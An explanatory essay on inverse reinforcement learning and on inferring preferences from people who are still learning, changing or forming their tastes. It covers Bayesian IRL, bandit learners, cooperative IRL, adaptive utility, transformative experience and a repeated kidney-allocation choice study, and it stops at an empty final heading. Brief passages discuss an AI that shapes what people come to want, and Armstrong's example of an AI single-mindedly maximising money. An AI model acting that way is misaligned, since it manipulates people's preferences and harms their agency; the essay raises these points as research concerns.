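# Inferring the Preferences of People Who Are Still Learning What They Want

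## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and what the person is assumed to know

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone values from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The score is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). Nobody quite knows how to write one for tidying a table or picking somebody's next film, so the engineer gathers examples of people doing the task and looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, defined the problem as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model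 of its surroundings.

Economists had been studying a closely related problem for some time, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions and give Google Maps as the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

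Drivers on their way home mostly know whether they mind hills, but other people whose behaviour is recorded are less sure of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film service whose user is still sampling genres and has yet to discover that thrillers are their favourite. The user's early choices are experiments, and an observer who treats them as settled preferences will misjudge what the user likes.

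### Rewards, policies and decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which describes a task that unfolds in steps. For the driver, the state *s* at each step is the junction the car has reached and the traffic around it, and the available actions *a* are to turn left, turn right or go straight on. A transition rule T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

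The reward function R_θ(s,a) gives the score for taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward parameters θ set how much the person values each outcome. In the simplest case they are weights, such as a positive weight for each minute saved, a negative weight for each hill, and a positive weight for a view of the river. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

A good driver looks further than the next junction, so the quantity that matters for choice is the total reward to come. For an action *a* taken now, with the best choices afterwards, it is

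Q_θ(s,a) = R_θ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q_θ(s′,a′).

The value of a turn, Q, is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the places it might lead. Anyone who knows θ and the transition rule can compute Q, and from Q the best policy. The inverse problem is to work back from the person's choices to θ. Doing so also requires what *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls a "model of behavior", a stated relation between the reward and the policy that the algorithm can invert. This model contains the assumptions about what the person knows and whether they are still learning, often without much discussion.

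### Inference as a Bayesian update

In the version that Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2007, the observer (the system doing the inferring) starts with a prior probability for every candidate θ. The demonstrator (the person whose choices it records) acts. The observer then raises the probability of each θ that made the action likely and lowers the others, by Bayes' rule:

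P(θ | choices) ∝ P(choices | θ) · P(θ).

The term P(choices | θ) is the likelihood, and it needs a choice rule. If demonstrators never erred, a single slip would rule out the true θ for good. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used the Boltzmann rule, borrowed from statistical physics:

P(a | s,θ) ∝ exp(β Q_θ(s,a)).

Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the available actions gives a probability. Better actions are more likely, and β sets how much more. The demonstrator picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. Such a demonstrator is called *noisily optimal*, because they choose the truly best option most often but make random errors.

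*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses a small world of apples and bananas that makes a good worked example. The two hypotheses are that the person prefers apples and that they prefer bananas. Let the preferred fruit be worth 1 and the other 0, let β be 1, and let the observer start with 50% on each hypothesis. Since there is only one step, Q equals the reward. An apple-lover takes the apple with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and a banana-lover does so about 27% of the time. If the person takes an apple, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they prefer apples from 50% to 73%. A second apple raises it to 88%, and a banana after that returns it to 73%. With β at 5, the first apple alone would have raised it past 99%, so the observer's confidence depends heavily on how reliable it assumes the person to be.

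Giles and Chan also consider the case where the person reaches for one fruit but gets the other with probability ε. At ε = 0.2, the two actions differ in expected reward by only 0.6, and the first reach for an apple raises the observer's probability that the person prefers apples to about 65%. At ε = 0.5, the person's choice has no effect on which fruit they get, so the observer learns nothing about their preferences from a demonstrator of this kind.

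Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness in a person's choices as error. Economists prefer to say that the person makes no error. In their account, each option has a temporary extra attraction, such as a mood or a craving, that the person feels but the observer cannot see, and the person always takes the option with the highest total value. Rawat and Rust explain that if these hidden shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this account gives the same exponential formula. In tasks with many steps, Q differs between the two accounts because the economists' account has the person also plan for future shocks. Both accounts assume that the person knows θ perfectly.

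Even with the right choice rule, behaviour does not generally determine the reward. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q between the actions open in a state, and many reward functions produce the same differences. In a four-state example from Ramachandran and Amir, the same behaviour makes sense whether the reward is in the first, second or third of the states the demonstrator keeps returning to, so they report a distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Rawat and Rust point out that a function setting the "reward" of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally not the person's reward. They also report that a method of this family correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in held-out data. This is good evidence that the method predicts drivers' routes, but much weaker evidence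 about what the drivers care about. A method that has inferred the wrong reward may predict well on the current roads and fail when they change.

### Bandits, regret, and the reason to try things

So far the demonstrator has had nothing to learn. The standard model of someone who does have something to learn is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose average payoffs the person can learn only by trying them. It is named after a row of slot machines.

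Suppose a woman starts a new job and has three places nearby for lunch. On average she would rate them 8, 6 and 5 out of 10, but any single lunch may be better or worse, and on her first day she knows none of this. Each day she can exploit, by going to the place she has liked best so far, or explore, by going somewhere she knows less about. Suppose she tries each place once and scores the best one 4 and the others 6 and 5. If she only exploits from then on, she settles on the second-best place and may never learn that another is better.

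Regret measures the cost. It is the reward lost, in total, by not always choosing the best option. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write its expected value as

Σ_i Δ_i · E[n_i],

where Δ_i is the gap between the best arm's average and that of arm *i*, and n_i is the number of times the person chose arm *i*. If over thirty lunches our newcomer goes 20 times to the best place, 6 times to the second and 4 times to the third, her regret is 2 × 6 + 3 × 4 = 24 points. The stuck eater loses about 2 points a day for as long as she holds the job. A low-regret learner does better than that: her total regret still grows, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per lunch shrinks towards zero.

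Several simple learning rules (ways of turning past experience into the next choice) keep some exploration going. One, called ε-greedy, picks the current favourite most days and a random option on the rest. Another adds to each option's average a bonus that shrinks the more often the person has tried it, so that rarely tried options get another chance. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) cites the classical result that, whatever the strategy, there are bandit problems on which expected regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time.

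When a colleague who has eaten in the neighbourhood for ten years goes to the third place, it is a slip or a whim, and the Boltzmann rule describes his choice tolerably well. The newcomer goes there to find out whether she likes it, but an observer who records only who ate where cannot tell the difference.

### Where the two assumptions enter

Ramachandran and Amir are unusually frank about what they take for granted. Their demonstrator, they write, is trying to maximise total reward and is not, for example, using an ε-greedy policy to explore; and the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what happened at earlier steps. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, put the same two conditions into their account of the standard method, which has "an expert who knows the reward function" following a fixed policy. With both in place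 the likelihood of a whole record of choices is a plain product:

P(choices | θ) = Π_t P(a_t | s_t, θ), with P(a_t | s_t, θ) ∝ exp(β Q_θ(s_t, a_t)).

The exponent contains Q_θ, the value of an action under the person's true tastes, so the model assumes that the person already knows θ. Someone who is still learning their tastes acts instead on an estimate, Q̂_t, based on their experience so far. Giles and Chan simulate people like this, with all estimates starting at zero. Such a person's first choice of fruit is random and carries no information about θ, but an observer who assumes they choose using Q_θ still becomes more confident that they prefer that fruit, moving from 50% to 73%.

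For a learner, the probability of the choice at step *t* depends on earlier choices and how they turned out, so each factor should be conditioned on that history. The standard product leaves the history out and assumes stationarity, meaning that the person follows the same rule at every step. In the fruit example, the odds in favour of "prefers apples" are then exp(β × (apples taken − bananas taken)), which doesn't depend on the order of the choices. The observer ends at exactly 50% whether the person takes four bananas and then four apples, or four apples and then four bananas. Most people would guess that the person in the first case tried bananas and then switched to apples. Methods that infer rewards from a bandit learner rely on this order.

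The assumptions can fail separately. A person may know what counts as success and still change policy, like the operator in one of Giles and Chan's examples who gets quicker at demonstrating a robotics task as its mechanics become clear. A person may also follow a fixed rule based on a mistaken idea of their own tastes, roughly as the stuck eater does after her first week. Whether tastes are unknown or changing is a further, difficult question. Lowering β to treat the learning as noise doesn't help because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, Boltzmann rationality models failure to optimise a reward, not learning or exploring. A low β spreads errors evenly over the record, whereas a learner's errors tend to come early, and each one influences the next choice.

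Adding the person's beliefs about each option's payoff to the state can restore stationarity, an approach Rawat and Rust mention in connection with "learning by doing". The newcomer at lunch may then be following a single fixed rule for choosing based on what she has tasted. But the observer cannot see her beliefs and has to reconstruct them from her choices, usually without seeing the outcomes of those choices.

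The assumptions can be reasonable. Ramachandran and Amir allow that the demonstrator may have acquired the policy by reinforcement learning, as long as the learning is over when the recording starts. Experimenters often arrange this by giving participants practice before collecting data, and Giles and Chan's simulations provide some support for doing so. This works where practice is possible and the task stays the same, as with taxi drivers. However, a film service cannot require customers to work out their tastes before they use it.

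### The human who observes θ

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the first assumption a rule of a game between a person and a robot. It proposes the game as a formal account of how a machine could come to serve a person's values, and it criticises ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on two grounds. First, a robot that adopts the reward of a person heading for the coffee machine will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, a person who acts as though nobody were watching is often a poor teacher.

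"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human H and a robot R act in the same world and both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on θ, which the definition describes as "static reward parameters, only observed by H". At the start, an initial state and a value of θ are drawn at random from a prior that both players know. The human sees θ, but the robot has to learn about it from what the human does, and its own reward depends on getting θ right. The robot is therefore an assistant that acts on the person's behalf as well as observing them.

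Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosen one of the older restrictions considerably by letting the human's policy depend on the entire history of play, so the human can teach. They prove that acting like a lone expert is not, in general, the best policy. In their navigation example, the expert heads for the highest reward, so the robot learns little except where that reward is. It learns more about the rewards overall from a route that passes through several good spots. People do something similar. Ho and colleagues told participants where the reward was in a grid and had them move to it, asking some of them to show a partner where it was. Those participants took a path that distinguished the true goal from the other possible goals on an average of 1.82 out of 3 occasions, compared with 1.05 for participants who were simply doing the task.

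The cooperative game is easier to solve because the human knows θ from the start. Planning for two players with private information is generally very hard. Here the only private information is the human's initial observation of θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a single-planner problem in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. To play optimally, the robot then needs to track only the world state and its own belief about θ. If the human were learning θ from private experience, each round would add information the robot had not seen, and the reduction would not work without changes. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls the cooperative game the "base case" of a wider class of assistance games, then considers a bandit setting in which the human does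 not know beforehand which arm is best.

### Russell's question

According to Guo and colleagues, Russell asked in 1998 whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Much of the work that followed studied behaviour after learning. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Later researchers allowed for noise, false beliefs about how the world works and limited powers of planning, but Giles and Chan found in 2020 that the vast majority of this work still used demonstrators whose policy never changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, made much the same criticism in May 2026.

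Guo and colleagues give a reason to think that inferring rewards from people who are still learning, which has been neglected, may even be more promising than inferring them from experts. In a bandit problem, an expert keeps pulling the best arm, which shows that the other arms are worse but not by how much. A learner has to give up the other arms at some point, and how long that takes is a clue to how much worse they are.

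## Unknown, changing and unformed preferences

The time a learner takes to give up an option is evidence about her tastes only if those tastes were already fixed. The newcomer looking for a lunch place probably has fixed tastes, so one of the three places suits her best and she has yet to discover which. But she might also grow to like spicy food because she keeps eating it. And if a colleague asks whether she would rather eat well alone or badly in company, she may have no preference until she thinks about it, and her answer may then depend on how the colleague worded the question. An observer trying to infer her reward parameters θ is looking for something different in each case.

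### Three models of a person without settled tastes

In preference discovery, θ is fixed and the person has only a belief about it. Let b(θ) be the probability she gives to each candidate θ. She chooses an option *a*, has an experience *x* (the taste of a curry, say) and updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(x | a, θ) · b(θ).

She infers her own preferences much as a Bayesian observer would, but she can also taste the food. The observer is right if it recovers θ, and in principle it could do so before she does. To predict her choice tomorrow, it also needs b. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a fixed target in one of their models. They require the total gap between the learner's estimated reward and the true one, over all rounds, to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, which makes sense only if there is a single true reward to approach.

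In preference change, the reward parameters themselves move:

θ′ ~ G(· | θ, a, x).

The rule G gives the probability of each new θ based on what the person has just done and felt. In the pure case she always knows her current θ, so she has nothing to discover, and the observer's estimate is right only for a particular date. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) contains a restricted version in which nature fixes the whole sequence of θs before play begins, so neither player's actions can alter what the human will want next. The human knows the current θ when choosing each action.

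When a person's tastes change, an assistant also has to decide which ones to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats this question as central. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a work of economic theory, suggests judging the person's welfare by their earlier preferences if the change came from giving in to temptation, and by their later ones if it came from illness or parenthood.

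Preferences are unformed when no determinate θ exists until reflection or questioning produces one:

θ = F(h, q).

Here *h* is what the person brings, such as memories, habits and half-worked-out attitudes, and *q* is the process, including the wording and order of any questions. Before the process starts, an observer can truthfully report at most the range of θs that different processes would produce. If every reasonable *q* leads to the same θ, the situation hardly differs from discovery. If reasonable processes lead to different θs, no amount of data will show which one was true all along, and the observer can be right only in the sense of having used a good process.

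### Facts, skill and appetite

People can also choose badly or inconsistently even when their tastes are settled. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who know what they like but have false beliefs about the world and trouble sticking to plans. They choose by the Boltzmann rule, based on what they believe about the state of the world, and they multiply the value of anything *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*). If *k* is 1, such a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. Yet she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 (discounted values of $3.44 and $3.23), and changes her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

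In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. Their model infers tastes, beliefs and self-control together, and assigns a probability to each of these explanations. Given three trips on which someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, it estimated a 59% chance that the person prefers the café. A model that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 points) judged that the person preferred the café. This suggests that people don't simply count choices, though the majority was narrow and agreement with onlookers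 doesn't show that the model is right about anyone's tastes.

Beth may be mistaken about a shop, while the newcomer may be mistaken about what she herself likes. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, separates the state of nature, which determines what a person gets, from the person's "state of mind", which determines how much it is worth to her. Beth could phone the noodle shop to find out whether it is open, and an observer could read the sign on the door, but neither can look up whether Beth would enjoy a dish she has never eaten. Evidence about one state can still be evidence about the other. Houlding imagines a shop whose owner is good at guessing which cake the day's customers will prefer, so carrot cake in the window gives a customer a small reason to think she would like it.

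An observer that ignores a person's mistaken beliefs makes a simple error about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer that assumes the person knew the café was closed concludes that they wanted a walk.

Lacking skill is different from not knowing what one wants. A chess beginner knows that she wants to win but can't find the moves. Her error is in the part of Q that forecasts where a move leads, whereas a person discovering her tastes has the reward part wrong. For tasks with many steps, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give one of their learners an estimate of Q that improves over time, without specifying which part improves. This makes their results more general, but an observer can't tell whether such a learner is finding out what she likes or how to get it.

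Someone who has eaten doughnuts two days running may want soup on the third because of satiation, even though θ hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new. The reward of a doughnut depends on how many she has had lately, so the modeller can add that count to the state and keep the ordinary fixed-θ model. A fair practical test for satiation is whether the appetite returns after a week without doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues offered "wanted variety" as one explanation of Alice's detour, people who had seen two earlier trips to the café found temptation more plausible.

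### Adaptive utility

The theory of preference discovery is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe trying things out as an investment with a payoff in information: the more a person explores early on, the sooner she can determine her own utility function. Houlding's thesis develops their idea. A person who is unsure of θ values an option at its average over the tastes she might turn out to have:

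value of a = Σ_θ b(θ) · u(a | θ).

Houlding's running example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a banana will be worth 9 and a 60% chance that it will be worth 1, which averages to 4.2. If she will only ever buy one piece of fruit, she should take the apple, and under the theory her choice is the same as if she were certain that a banana is worth 4.2.

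With two lunches, the advice changes. Two apples are worth 10. If she starts with a banana, she gets 4.2 on average. The next day she can have another banana if she liked the first or an apple if she didn't, and that second lunch is worth 6.6 on average. The total is 10.8, so she should buy the banana first, even though she expects to enjoy it less than an apple.

A utility function fixes a person's ranking of options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but its units are arbitrary, and the average depends on them. Multiplying both values by three in the case where she turns out to love bananas gives 27 for a banana and 15 for an apple. Her preferences in that case are unchanged, but the average is now 11.4 for a banana and 9 for an apple, so she should buy the banana even for a single lunch. The average is therefore meaningless until the possible tastes are put on a common scale.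 Houlding reports that Boutilier, a later contributor to the theory, did this by assuming that the best and worst outcomes are the same whatever the person's tastes. Houlding argues that a common scale is possible without this assumption, although it requires the woman to compare gambles over what her own tastes might be.

A first taste of an unfamiliar food is among the cases that fit adaptive utility best, but other cases fit it badly. Cyert and DeGroot, who founded the theory, cited fads as evidence for it, arguing that consumers revise their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that their tastes themselves change. Cyert and DeGroot also described a house seller who receives an offer at the asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. Adaptive utility can explain this only if the mere arrival of an offer teaches the seller something about their tastes.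 A simpler explanation is that the seller had never settled on a price they would actually accept.

### Discovered or constructed

Economists and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether tastes that people can't yet report are waiting to be discovered or don't exist yet. The economist Charles Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) took the first view, proposing the "discovered preference hypothesis". As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, everyone has coherent preferences, but biases can distort choices in unfamiliar tasks, and with enough incentive and experience people reach considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that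 the hypothesis appears to insulate the standard economic theory of choice from contrary experiments. A defender can always reply that the participants hadn't had enough opportunity to discover what they wanted.

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, presents the other side with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Translated to tastes, the umpire who calls them as he sees them reads a value that exists, like body temperature, and may misread it, which is preference discovery. The one who calls them as they are knows his values as he knows the multiplication table, like the demonstrator in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the last umpire. (None of the three has to deal with a strike zone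 that moves, so the joke has no room for preference change.)

Slovic's evidence comes mostly from preference reversals. Choosing between two bets and pricing them should give the same ranking, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale give the same ranking of two stones by weight. But in a casino study, 87% of the players who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people pay more attention to the amount a bet could pay when they name a price, and give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. If the ranking depends on the method, then F(h, q) does vary with *q*, at least for bets.

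Slovic also reports that two groups of economists eventually got rid of the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott's supporters can say that those traders discovered their preferences, and Slovic's that they became consistent because inconsistency was costing them money. Both sides expect consistent behaviour at the end, so observing it can't settle whether the traders had the same preferences at the start. A better test would be whether different kinds of practice lead similar people to the same preferences. Sugden reports that, in experiments with his colleagues, departures from the standard theory often survived repeated, paid experience, which counts against Plott's hypothesis as a general rule.

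In emails that Sugden published, Daniel Kahneman, a founder of behavioural economics, took a position between the two. He thought that people who give conflicting answers often know which one better expresses their "true self". For example, someone who has lost a theatre ticket may refuse to buy another, though they would still buy one after losing the same sum in cash. Kahneman had noticed informally that people who considered the lost ticket first often changed their answer after considering the lost cash, while those who considered the cash first kept their answer. But when he showed people that they had chosen differently between the same health programmes, depending on whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them.

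This suggests deciding question by question whether there is a taste to discover. An observer could show a person her conflicting answers and see whether she disowns one. Sugden is sceptical that a "true self" lies behind such judgements, since her view of which answer is truer may also depend on the context. The test has some value, but it would have to give the same result in several contexts.

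When a preference is unformed, Slovic advises paying attention to how it gets made. He quotes an earlier article in which he and two colleagues ask survey designers to act "not as archaeologists" but as architects, building something they can defend. The process should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. Slovic also discusses doctors who help patients decide on treatment. If the conversation partly creates the patient's preference, the doctor has to help form it deliberately without dominating the patient, which is harder than finding out what the patient wants.

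The same difficulty arises for companies that train language models on people's ratings of answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes people as drawing on whichever considerations are salient when they are asked, so they may answer differently a second time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question could shift people's stated preferences. As a result, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, a system that shapes what people come to want may look as good as one that respects their agency if engineers judge both only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences.

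### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes experiences that both teach people something and change them. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it is of a new kind and teaches you what it is like, which no description could have done. It is *personally transformative* if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. A transformative experience is both, and on Paul's account, learning what the experience is like leads to the change in what you care about. Paul gives the playful example of accepting an invitation to become a vampire and the serious one of having a child.

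Both parts of the definition cause trouble for adaptive utility. The theory requires a person to attach a value to each outcome under each taste she might have, and Paul holds that she can't do this for an experience unlike any she has had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out several replies. Someone who has tasted green and red grapes can make a reasonable guess about a yellow one. And if everyone who looks into a mystery box is pleased but can't describe what they saw, it is sensible to decide to look. Paul answers that a person who relies on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, because she is not choosing by what the experience will be like for her. Paul may be right about the grounds of her choice, but she can still form a belief about whether she will be pleased, which is all the model of discovery requires.

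Changed preferences are harder to accommodate because it is unclear which self's preferences should guide the decision. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighting the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. He therefore needs a way to match the scales of earlier and later selves, the same problem Houlding found in comparing a person's possible tastes. Paul objects that Pettigrew's approach treats one's future self like another member of a committee. The encyclopedia also retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist, heir to a fortune, who expects his preferences to change and rejects the later ones in advance. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

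Parenthood, then, usually combines discovery with change, but how much of each depends on the person. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul accepts this and concludes that becoming a parent might not be transformative for such a person, because they had the relevant experience earlier. An observer therefore can't sort major life events into "discovery" and "change" without knowing what each person has already been through.

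An acquired taste may be the hardest case, though the stakes are lower. Someone might dislike her first few cups of coffee and enjoy the tenth. One account is that coffee always suited her and the early cups misled her. Another is that drinking it changed her tastes. A third is that θ is fixed and her enjoyment of a cup depends on how many she has drunk, the reverse of satiation. All three can predict the same purchases. The difference matters to an assistant that could persuade her to persist after the second cup, because it would be helping her discover her tastes on the first account and changing them on the second. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about love, which can transform a person through a long series of steps, none of which is transformative by itself.

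*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a partial solution, which is to assume that people's preferences change only because they learn about their own desires. An assistant can then aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. This works when she is only learning what she likes, but not when her preferences would still change through drift, transformation or her own will even if she were fully informed. It may also be unclear whether a change is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements became more regular over several sessions but took fewer features of each case into account. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have stopped considering all the information.

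### "What do you really want?"

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that treating people as though they knew θ can end very badly. In his illustration, an AI asks a person what they really want. The person says money, and when the AI asks whether they are sure, they say yes.

The argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. The AI assumes that the person knows their true reward function.
2. Somebody who knew it, and who had a chance to correct a wrong answer, would have done so.
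3. The AI therefore takes the matter as settled and sets about maximising money.
4. In fact the person was consulting a simplified picture of their life, in which money goes together with comfort, freedom and other people's respect. The picture is reliable only in ordinary circumstances.
5. A single-minded maximiser of money can bring about circumstances that are far from ordinary, in which money no longer brings any of these things.

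Armstrong instead treats people as having many partial models of the world, each with clear preferences inside it, which some process must synthesize into a reward function. An AI working on that assumption would keep asking questions. For example, it might ask whether the person would still want money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them. Armstrong acknowledges that the synthesis may fail, and that assuming people know θ is harmless in many circumstances.

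One reply is that the problem is the AI's crude model of error. Suppose the AI thinks a person is equally likely to want money itself or what money usually brings. If it assumes people answer correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the first answer of "money" raises the probability that they want money itself to 95%, and a confirmation raises it to 99.7%, so another question hardly seems worthwhile. Now suppose the AI allows a 50% chance that someone who wants what money brings will say "money" out of habit, and then confirm it out of the same habit. After both answers the probability is only 67%, and repeating the question will never raise it. Asking whether the person would want money that buys nothing could settle the matter, so this AI has a reason to ask.

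Steinhardt and Evans give a worked example of the same effect. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer that allows only for random error is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. An observer that also allows for the discounting described by Evans and colleagues never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

So the reply defeats the money example if there is a true θ behind the simplified answer and the AI's list of possible errors includes the one the person is making. The second condition is hard to meet, because an observer gives no weight to a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Steinhardt and Evans's more cautious observer stayed unsure because they had put hyperbolic discounting on its list.

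The first condition fails when preferences are unformed. Even a robot that asks good questions may assume that every question has an answer. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, identifies which features of a task a person's teaching has left open and asks about them, but it assumes that the person has "true preference weights". If someone's answers depend on the order of the questions, such a robot will treat conflicts between the answers as noise, and it may become confident in a θ that its own questions helped to produce. A richer model of error does not help, because the person has not made an error. To detect the problem, the robot would have to ask the same questions in a different order and be able to conclude that the person has not yet made up their mind.

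## Evidence on how people learn and revise their preferences

The simplest test of how settled people's preferences are is to ask them the same question more than once. A changed answer shows only that something differed between the two occasions. The person may have learned what they want, changed their mind or never had a view, but they may also have been tired or misread the screen. Experiments differ in how many of these explanations they can rule out.

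### The same kidney patients, several days running

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The same six pairs came up twice in every session, so anyone who completed all five sessions saw each of them ten times. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which side of the screen each patient appeared on.

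Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The results describe only the 404. People who return for several sessions of kidney dilemmas may be more careful than average, so the general public could well be less consistent.

Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. However, someone with fixed tastes who follows the Boltzmann rule would also change their answers most often when two patients are close in value. With β at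 1, differences in value of about 2.75 and 1.4 would produce departure rates of 6% and 20%.

The researchers therefore also looked for changes in how people decided. For each person in each session, they fitted a statistical model that estimated the weight of every feature. They then checked how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the participants into four groups, using the median on both measures.

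| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | A fairly simple rule at the start, with growing weight on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | A more complex rule at the start, which became simpler in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change in the rule |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features throughout, with large shifts in their weights |

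The suggested explanations are that the two groups with stable answers simplified their decisions, the group of 55 followed a complex but steady rule, and the group of 153 either changed their weights or answered haphazardly. The group of 153 answered faster than the group of 55, so they may have deliberated less. The evidence that their weights shifted a lot is weaker than it looks, because the measure sums the squared changes between sessions and so can only grow, even for someone whose weights fluctuate around the same average.

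Models trained on people's answers did worse where the answers were unstable. The researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the neural network in every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can be right both times about a person who answers the same question in two ways.

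For the group unstable in both respects, a model's predictions got worse the more questions people had answered since it was trained. This happened with models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed statistical significance for the second. If these people had only been making slips at a constant rate, they would have been as hard to predict a day later as a week later. Something about their choices was probably shifting, though it might have been their concentration rather than their preferences.

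Keswani and colleagues stress that they could not tell from choices alone why people changed. Those whose rules became simpler may have been tired rather than clearer about what mattered. Those who kept weighing many features may not have formed a preference yet, or may have thought each case deserved fresh consideration. An AI developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue, follow a considered change of mind, and keep questioning someone who was still undecided. The researchers call the inability to distinguish these explanations a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

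Asking people for their reasons has problems too. Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices was largest in the two groups with stable answers, probably because people in those groups named more features than they used. The study also covered days rather than years, and its participants were not doctors and had no real kidney to allocate.

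### Does practice make choices steadier?

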